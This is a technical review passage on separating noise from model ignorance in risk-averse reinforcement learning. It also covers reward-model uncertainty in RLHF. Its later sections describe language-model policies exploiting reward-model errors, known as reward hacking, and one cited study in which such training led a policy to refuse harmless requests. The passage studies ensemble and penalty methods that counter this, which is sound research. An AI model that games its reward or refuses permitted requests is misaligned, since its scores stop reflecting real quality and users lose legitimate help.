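If all ten candidates have the same value, it doesn't matter which is chosen, so harmless noise adds no penalty. Beside a cliff, a candidate that goes over the edge ranks last, so it always stays in the draw. With α = 0.5, the simulated chance of going over roughly doubles, from 0.62% to 1.2% per stretch at 15 centimetres from the edge. The value doesn't have to change at a constant rate for the method to work, as long as the value estimate is low for going over.

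CVaR at 10% penalises both ignorance and noise in a small example where the agent takes one action and its reward equals the next state. Action 1 has the highest predicted average reward but lies outside the data. Among the actions in the data, 0.4 has the highest average. CVaR rejects action 1 because the ensemble's predictions for it differ, and ranks −0.35 above 0.4 because the outcomes of 0.4 vary more. Rejecting action 1 protects any policy from the model's errors, but rejecting 0.4 gives up average reward, which makes sense only if bad outcomes matter more than the average.

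Rigter and colleagues measured this sacrifice in two tasks. In the first, a currency-exchange task, the agent must convert all 100 units of its currency into another before a deadline. The exchange rate starts near 1 and drifts randomly towards 1.5, so waiting gets a better rate on average but sometimes a worse one. In the second, the agent sets the doses of two HIV drugs every 20 days over 1,000 days, while the drugs' effectiveness varies randomly. The table gives the average return and CVaR at 10%, on a scale where a random policy averages 0 and an expert averages 100.

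| Method | Currency, average | Currency, CVaR | HIV, average | HIV, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 78.8 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 53.9 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 80.1 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 47.3 |
| 1R2R without risk-aversion | 99.7 | 31.4 | 56.7 | 41.2 |
| RAMBO | 99.6 | 28.7 | 73.3 | 52.5 |
| CODAC | 74.0 | 67.6 | 59.9 | 26.7 |
| MOPO | 64.7 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(RAMBO trains its model to be pessimistic but maximises the average return. CODAC is a risk-averse method that uses no dynamics model.)

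In the currency task, risk-aversion doubled the CVaR and reduced the average return by about a fifth. A single model gave almost the same result as the ensemble, even though it has no disagreement between models to penalise. Nearly all of the useful caution therefore came from accounting for noise, and a penalty on disagreement alone would probably not have produced it.

The HIV task shows no such trade-off, since 1R2R had both the highest average and the highest CVaR, with RAMBO close behind. The version without risk-aversion scored lower partly because training became unstable in some runs.

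MOPO's penalty on predicted noise should make it too cautious, and its low averages are consistent with that, but they are weak evidence. Rigter and colleagues tuned every method for CVaR, so MOPO could have averaged more than 64.7. They also tried only two penalty weights, 1 and 5, and the results varied widely between training runs. The exchange rate is equally random whatever the agent does, so penalising that randomness would favour early conversion only if converting everything ended the episode.

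The HIV result is equally hard to interpret. ATAC, which has no dynamics model and no penalty on predicted noise, averaged only 1.0 on HIV. Rigter and colleagues did not test MOPO with the noise removed from its penalty, so the cause is unknown.

Rigter and colleagues also added random pushes, like gusts of wind, to the Hopper and Walker2D running tasks. On one Hopper dataset with strong pushes, recorded while a policy was still learning, risk-aversion raised the CVaR from 30.5 to 51.4 and the average from 48.4 to 114.3. Such a large gain in the average suggests that 1R2R also prevented the policy from exploiting the model's errors. They report no single-model version for these tasks, so the two effects can't be separated.

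The method did much worse on datasets that included expert behaviour. With strong pushes on Walker2D, it averaged 49.9 with a CVaR of 10.8. TD3+BC, which uses no model and keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, averaged 107.0 with a CVaR of 60.2.

Choosing α is also difficult because 1R2R applies it at every step, while the user cares about the whole episode. If each of 50 steps adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the return, the 10% CVaR of the total is about 12 below the mean. Keeping only the worst half of the outcomes at every step (α = 0.5) lowers the total by about 40. Matching the 10% CVaR of the whole episode would require an α of about 0.87. The real data in each batch softens the effect, but Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can be overly conservative. They chose α for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment.

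They also note that a single α can't penalise epistemic uncertainty heavily and aleatoric uncertainty lightly. An engineer who lowers α because the model has too little data also makes the policy more averse to gusts that the model predicts perfectly.

### Separate prices

The idea of setting the two kinds of caution separately predates 1R2R. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) proposed a criterion that penalises risk from model error but not from noise. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) added noise aversion in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, so that an expert can trade off the two risks.

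Vlastelica and colleagues use different signs as well as different weights. Their method, RAZER, is a planner that learns while it acts. It simulates many sequences of actions, concentrates on the cheapest ones, carries out the first action and then plans again. The cost of a sequence is

expected task cost + w_A × noise − w_E × ignorance + safety cost

The noise term sums the square root of the average predicted variance at each step, and the ignorance term does the same with the epistemic variance. RAZER measures noise along random trajectories and ignorance along the mean predictions. Ignorance lowers the cost because RAZER can still explore. An offline policy would need ignorance to raise the cost, but its designer could still choose the two weights independently.

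RAZER's safety cost uses the total spread of the simulated states. At each step, RAZER fits a bell curve to these states, computes the chance that the robot is in a forbidden region, and adds a large cost if this chance exceeds a limit δ. Vlastelica and colleagues consider separating the two kinds of uncertainty "neither required nor desirable" here, since only the chance of entering the region matters.

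One experiment tested the noise penalty in a maze where an agent must cross lava by one of three bridges. The shortest has random crosswinds, a longer one has no wind and no walls, and the longest has walls. With a well-trained model, a planner that minimised only the expected cost reached the goal in 58% of runs. Adding the noise penalty raised the success rate to as high as 96%. When the penalty's weight was very large, the agent became so cautious that it moved only slowly.

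In principle, the expected cost already accounts for falling into the lava. But Vlastelica and colleagues point out that a planner detects the danger only if one of its simulated trajectories fails. If the chance of a fall is 2%, 20 trajectories will include no fall about two thirds of the time. The noise penalty doesn't depend on sampling a fall, so it can compensate when the simulation misses rare outcomes.

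In a version of HalfCheetah with random disturbances above a certain speed, the noise penalty led to higher returns sooner. Without it, the robot accelerated into the noisy range, lost its balance and ended up slower. In another task, a robot arm had to carry a box across a table while noise loosened its grip over most of the distance. With the penalty, the arm slid the box along the table and lifted it only where there was no noise. It dropped the box in fewer than 20% of runs, even with considerable noise. The planner in this task used noisy copies of the true simulator, so it had no epistemic uncertainty.

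In these three tasks the noise was also dangerous, because it could push the agent into lava, make it lose its balance or loosen its grip. None of them has an equivalent of the wide road, so the results show that penalising harmful noise helps, but they don't show how much the same penalty reduces performance where noise is harmless.

Vlastelica and colleagues tested RAZER's probabilistic safety penalty by giving HalfCheetah a low virtual ceiling and by having a four-legged robot lean towards a target without touching a fragile object. RAZER rarely violated either limit, whereas the planner without the penalty often did. The penalty made the four-legged robot track its target slightly less accurately.

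*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in an offline driving task. A short route crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. A longer detour is safe, but the short route still has the higher average reward. The dataset covers the other cells well but includes each hazardous cell only a few times.

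An agent that maximised the average reward always took the short route. An agent that minimised CVaR using the estimated crash rates also took it whenever the data contained no crashes, which is common in small datasets. The crash rate is about 10% per cell, so five visits to each cell will produce no crashes about 20% of the time.

The third agent uses the method Löhr and colleagues propose, which plans for the worst crash rate that is plausible given the data. If a rate counts as plausible when it makes the observations at least 5% as likely as the best-fitting rate does, five visits without a crash leave rates of up to 45% plausible, and a hundred leave rates of up to 3%. This agent never crashed. It avoided the short route with few observations because it did not know the crash rate, and with many because the known rate was too high. A penalty on ignorance alone would have faded as the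 data accumulated, and the agent might eventually have taken the short route.

Noise and ignorance can also be hardest to tell apart where the distinction matters most. Depeweg and colleagues studied a simulated system in which crossing one boundary sends the agent back to the other side. Epistemic uncertainty was highest near that boundary, although the data were scarcest elsewhere, because the sudden jump takes more data to learn. A cliff edge creates a similar jump, so a robot needs more trips there to learn the effects of the same gusts.

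### Average return, bad outcomes or a limit on harm

If the goal is the highest average return, a separate penalty for noise is unnecessary, even beside a cliff. If a fall loses 1,000 points, driving 15 centimetres from the edge loses an average of 6.2 points per stretch, while driving 24 centimetres away loses only 0.03, so maximising the average return already favours keeping away. This requires the reward to include the harm and the simulation to include the rare gusts that cause it. If either is missing, correcting the reward or simulating more trajectories is better than penalising noise everywhere, because neither remedy penalises driving on the wide road.

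In the driving task, the agent that had a 27% crash rate was doing what its objective required. If that rate is unacceptable, either the reward penalises crashes too little or average return is the wrong objective.

How often the policy will run also matters. Rigter notes in his thesis that noise averages out when a policy runs many times, so it is natural to use an objective that ignores it. In the currency results, averaging over just seven conversions is enough to give the policy without risk-aversion a higher CVaR at 10% (73.9) than 1R2R (73.2), assuming that returns follow a bell curve and conversions are independent. Someone who converts money once therefore has good reason to choose 1R2R, but a company that converts money every week probably doesn't.

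Even when a decision is repeated many times, each person affected can experience only one outcome. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive treatment that is best for most patients but harms a few. A hospital can average the results over thousands of patients, but a good average doesn't help those who are harmed. Rigter suggests that letting each patient choose may be better still.

When bad outcomes matter more than the average, noise should be penalised to the extent that it lowers the worst returns. CVaR does this directly. Penalising the variance of the return is a cruder substitute, because it also penalises unusually good outcomes. In *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), a variance penalty led an agent to go around a puddle with highly variable rewards instead of through it, which cut the variance of the return by 40–50% with a similar average. Planning for the worst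 plausible model protects against epistemic uncertainty but not against noise.

A third goal is to maximise the average return while limiting the chance of harm. The limit has to account for both noise and ignorance, but it has no effect on the wide road, where the chance of harm is practically zero. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), the agent similarly maximises its average reward while a CVaR constraint limits a quantity such as its speed. The experiments added random noise to every action to create some risk to manage.

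Such limits can still make a policy too cautious. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that risk-averse agents tend to explore too little and settle for poor policies, and sometimes never reach the goal. Their remedy is to explore with optimistic estimates of both reward and risk, and to give the risk more weight whenever it exceeds the limit. This remedy isn't available in offline learning, where the agent can't explore.

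A risk limit for each stretch of a route is also much looser than the same limit for the whole route. If RAZER's δ is 1% and the robot runs that risk on each of 40 stretches, the chance of at least one fall is 33%. Keeping the whole route below 1% requires a limit of about 0.025% per stretch. With gusts of 6 centimetres, the robot must then drive 21 centimetres from the edge instead of 14.

At such low probabilities, the shape of the distribution matters more than the split between noise and ignorance. Under a bell curve, a push of more than four standard deviations towards the edge has a 0.003% chance. Other distributions with the same standard deviation can make that chance as high as 5.9%. A few violent gusts a year could therefore make the cliff path dangerous even if the model had the right standard deviation. By the 5% standard used above, a thousand logged trips without a fall are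 still consistent with a chance of up to 0.3% per trip, so they are too few to show that the path meets a limit of 0.1%.

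## Noisy human preferences and reward-model penalties

The robot's noise came from its surroundings. A language model faces no such disturbance, because each word it produces is added to the text exactly as chosen. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out that when developers train a language model on human preferences, the reward is uncertain, not the next state. The noise comes from the people who judge the responses.

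### Training against a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives every response a score r. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that only the difference between the two rewards matters:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

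A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The reward difference is therefore the log-odds of the choice, the logarithm of the odds that people choose A. The language model, which is the policy here, then learns to maximise

average reward − β × divergence from a reference model

The reference is usually the language model as it was before this stage, and β sets the price of moving away from it.

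A policy can exploit errors in a reward model just as it exploits errors in a dynamics model. Its score from the reward model keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy against a single reward model, and its real performance peaked after about 640 steps. Too little caution in training also led the policy to refuse harmless requests.

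The common countermeasure is to train several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree. In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared three methods of combining the scores. The table shows all three methods applied to two responses, each scored by five reward models.

| Rule | Scores 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 | Scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.4 | 1 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.5 | 1 |
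| Lowest score | −1 | 1 |

The first response has the higher mean score, but both cautious rules rank the second higher because four of the five models may share an error that the fifth lacks.

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula, in which an imaginary opponent may shift belief towards the low scores but pays for doing so:

effective reward = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β))

The full formula gives the mean score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so the penalty weight λ would be 1/(2β) and would not need tuning. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that using the same β to penalize the opponent and the policy is a simplification. The bell-curve version can be badly wrong with few models. For the first response and β = 0.1, it gives −7.6, far below any of the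 five scores, while the full formula gives −0.84. A variance estimated from five models also has a typical error of about 71%.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) replaces disagreement between reward models with a measure of how far a response's internal features lie from those of the fine-tuning data. This distance does not rise merely because people disagree about a response, but disagreement between reward models might. Hahami and colleagues stress that the variance between reward models is useful only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty.

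### Why people's choices vary

Suppose 60% of annotators choose response A. Everyone might find the choice hard and pick A with 60% probability, or 60% of people might always prefer A and the other 40% always prefer B. As with the two bags of coins, only repeated choices by the same people can distinguish these cases. If each person chooses twice, their choices will match 52% of the time if everyone is unsure, and every time if preferences are fixed.

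Fixed differences between people are noise only when a model's input doesn't identify whose preference it is predicting, just as wind is noise for a robot without a wind sensor.

Researchers also disagree about where the noise comes from. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, follows the Bradley–Terry assumption that each response has a fixed reward and all the randomness is in the choice. Uncertainty about the reward is then entirely epistemic. Sun and colleagues give each response a normal distribution of possible rewards, with a predicted mean and standard deviation, much like a dynamics model with a variance head. Choices between a single pair of responses aren't enough to tell which assumption is right. If the reward difference between responses A and B has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.8, people choose A about 73% of the time. They choose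 A just as often if the difference is fixed at 1.

### Near-ties are noisy but well determined

When people disagree about a good response, their choices are noisy. The scale used to measure uncertainty determines whether a penalty treats that response like an unfamiliar one. The standard errors below are for 100 independent comparisons of each pair.

| Share choosing A | Error of the choice probability | Reward difference | Error of the reward difference |
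|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.050 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.046 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 95% | 0.022 | 2.94 | 0.46 |

For a given number of comparisons, evenly split preferences have the largest error on the probability scale and the smallest on the log-odds scale, as with the coin tosses that illustrated SNGP. With a true probability p and n comparisons, the error of the estimated probability is √(p(1 − p)/n) and that of the log-odds is 1/√(n p(1 − p)). When A wins 95% of the time, a few more or fewer wins barely change the estimated probability but change the odds a great deal.

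Ensemble penalties usually work on the reward scale, so with equal data they should penalise a near-tie least. At λ = 0.5, the variance penalty is 0.02 for the 50% pair and 0.11 for the 95% pair, but it would be about 0.5 for a 50% pair with only four comparisons. On this scale, the penalty reflects a lack of data rather than divided opinion. With equal data, a penalty on the variance of the choice probability would instead be about five times as large for the 50% pair as for the 95% pair.

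One method in *RewardUQ* puts a Bayesian linear layer on top of a language model's internal features. Its full formula weights each comparison by p(1 − p), as SNGP does. The tested version leaves out this factor to save computation, so all comparisons count equally. An even split among annotators does not raise the uncertainty estimate in either version.

### Labels flipped at random

Annotators also make mistakes. If each label flips with probability ε, the observed share for A is ε + (1 − 2ε)p. Someone who knows ε can solve for p, but this divides the sampling error of the observed share by 1 − 2ε. The error grows by a factor of 1.25 at ε = 10%, 1.67 at 20% and 5 at 40%, and at 50% the labels carry no information.

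Flips also pull the observed share towards one half, which increases the sampling error for clear winners. The next table again uses 100 comparisons.

| | True share 50% | True share 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the probability, no flips | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| Error of the probability, 20% flips, corrected | 0.083 | 0.070 |
| Error of the reward difference, no flips | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Error of the reward difference, 20% flips, corrected | 0.33 | 1.5 |
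| Error of the reward difference, 20% flips, uncorrected | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The last row describes a reward model that doesn't correct for flipped labels. For the 95% pair, A wins in 77% of the labels, so the model fits a reward difference of 1.2 instead of 2.9. Its sampling error falls from 0.46 to 0.24 because the flips move A's win rate closer to 50%. The estimates from an ensemble trained this way could vary less as the labels get worse, even though every member underestimates the difference.

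This may explain the results of an experiment in which Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the labels in a preference dataset. Their method's uncertainty estimate rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. The spread of five ordinary reward models did not follow this pattern. A penalty meant to exclude noise needs an estimate that behaves like this spread, though Sun and colleagues count the result as a failure to detect aleatoric uncertainty.

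### What reward-model ensembles miss

The same ensemble also failed to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, which matters more for such a penalty. Its members were trained on general preference data, but their spread was about the same for ordinary chat as for mathematics, legal questions, and text in Chinese and Japanese. A penalty on that spread would not have discouraged the policy from producing text unlike the ensemble's training data.

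Reward models in an ensemble often start from the same pretrained language model, so they can share its mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that Gleave and Irving earlier found only a weak relation between an ensemble's uncertainty and its error, and gave the shared starting model as one reason.

Reward models can also give different scores when they agree about every preference. Adding 3 to every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so two models can predict the same choices with scores 3 points apart. *RewardUQ* describes a training term that prevents this by pulling the scores towards zero, and warns that researchers often overlook it. In its tests, no method of estimating uncertainty was consistently best. Methods that keep the language model's weights fixed did much better when that model had already been tuned as a reward model.

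*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where reward-model disagreement was higher on familiar responses. Sahoo and colleagues trained three policies with increasing pressure to stay near a reference model. As the pressure increased, the responses moved closer to the reward models' training data, yet average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09. Three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the rise to a loss of variety in the responses, but their measure of the policies' randomness hardly differed between the three.

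### Filtering out near-ties

A method can exclude noisy comparisons from training instead of penalising them. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) does this while collecting preferences during training, to use fewer expensive labels. For each prompt, the current policy generates 20 responses, and each of 20 small reward models on a shared encoder selects the best one. If the selections are widely split, an outside judge, called the oracle, provides the label. Otherwise, the label comes from the ensemble's average prediction.

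Before choosing a pair to label, AERO averages the entropy of its members' predicted choices, which gives the noise term of the entropy decomposition. It rejects pairs with an average above 0.6 nats, where the maximum is 0.693. A single prediction exceeds this limit when it lies between 29% and 71%, which corresponds to a reward difference of less than about 0.9. AERO therefore rejects a pair if all 20 members predict 60%, but keeps it available for the oracle if half predict 95% and half predict 5%, because the average entropy is then only 0.20 nats.

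The filter had a small measured effect. With it, AERO trained on about 5.5% fewer pairs than without it and had a slightly higher win rate in the second half of training. Most of the reduction in labels came from the votes. When Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the oracle at random, the average win rate was lower at every label budget they compared. On a small Llama model, the full method scored about the same on an independent test as the closest earlier method, using 27,300 oracle labels instead of 45,300.

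These experiments could not show whether the filter removes human noise, because the oracle was a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same pair. Every pair that the filter rejected as ambiguous had a fixed label that the ensemble could in principle have learned. The number of rejections peaked just after the filter came into use and then fell. Singhal and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the ensemble learning to separate the responses, so some of the uncertainty the filter measured was reducible.

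They also checked 6,381 pairs that the ensemble had labelled itself, all of which came from prompts with little disagreement and had passed the filter. The oracle gave the same label for only 76% of these pairs, so the ensemble members could be confident and agree, yet still be wrong about one pair in four.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) treats entropy in almost the opposite way. It trains models that judge the individual steps of a solution, and finds that entropy and ensemble spread complement each other in choosing what to label. The difference is reasonable, because a step in a proof is usually either right or wrong, so a 50% prediction often means the model has more to learn, whereas a 50% preference between two poems may already be accurate.

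### When the noise is a difference of preference

Rejecting near-ties discards useful information even if people simply find the choice hard. A comparison with a preference probability of 50% carries about five times as much information about the difference in reward as one at 95%. The filter therefore removes the comparisons that would determine reward differences most precisely, although their labels provide little evidence about which response the policy should prefer.

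The loss is greater when an even split hides strong preferences. Suppose half the users want blunt criticism of their writing and half want encouragement, and each group chooses its preferred style 95% of the time. Overall, each style is chosen 50% of the time, so a model without data on which group a user belongs to predicts a tie, and the filter removes the pair. For each user, though, the reward difference is 2.9 in favor of one style or the other. Keeping the pair and recording who made the choice would let a model learn both preferences, or learn when to ask users which style they want.

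Keeping the pair without that information doesn't necessarily help the minority. If 60% of people prefer short answers, the fitted reward difference is 0.41, and the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a short answer by e^(0.41/β). Starting from equal odds, it gives short answers 60% of the time at β = 1 but 98% of the time at β = 0.1. Dropping the pair would keep the policy closer to the reference model's even mix, so filtering can preserve a minority preference that optimisation would nearly eliminate.

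Annotators can also split because a response contains a subtle error that only half of them notice. Their disagreement is then the best available warning of the error. More careful checking would resolve the disagreement, so this uncertainty is epistemic even though it looks like annotator noise.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward wherever the ensemble's models disagree or the annotators disagree. The method assumes that the reward's expected error may increase with both kinds of disagreement. That is plausible when annotators disagree because of hidden errors, but not when they disagree about blunt and encouraging feedback, where each response is good for half the users.

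### Whether separating the two kinds helps training

Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than with nine other methods, in grid worlds and simulated running tasks with synthetic annotators. The comparison tests the combined discount, so it does not show how much each kind of uncertainty contributed. It also does not involve language models.

Sun and colleagues trained a language model with a penalty based on the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's responses to GPT-4o's at the best point in training.

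| Reward used in training | Highest win rate | Step reached |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble mean | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble mean − 0.5 × variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| Lowest score in the ensemble | 50.3% | 896 |
| Mean − 10 × overlap | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the decline but hardly changed the peak, and the variance penalty added less than one point to the ensemble mean. The overlap penalty did best, but when its weight was λ = 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

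Overlap mixes both kinds of uncertainty, so this result does not support removing noise from the penalty. Flipping 20% of labels shrinks a difference of 2.9 between two responses' mean rewards to 1.2. If each reward has a standard deviation of 1, the overlap rises from 0.34 to 0.83, so noisy labels can raise the penalty even if the predicted standard deviations stay the same. Subtracting the predicted standard deviation, the counterpart of MOPO's penalty, worked less well than subtracting the overlap. But neither version isolates epistemic uncertainty, and the reward model and penalty weight also differ in the comparison with the ensembles.

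None of these experiments trains a language model twice from the same human choices, once with the noise in the penalty and once without it. *RewardUQ* evaluates uncertainty estimates but does not train a policy, and AERO filters pairs without penalising the reward. A direct test would need several people's choices on each pair, and repeated choices by some of them, to tell mistakes from differences of preference. It would also need to check whether the policy still produces responses that large minorities prefer, because the average win rate can rise while those responses disappear.
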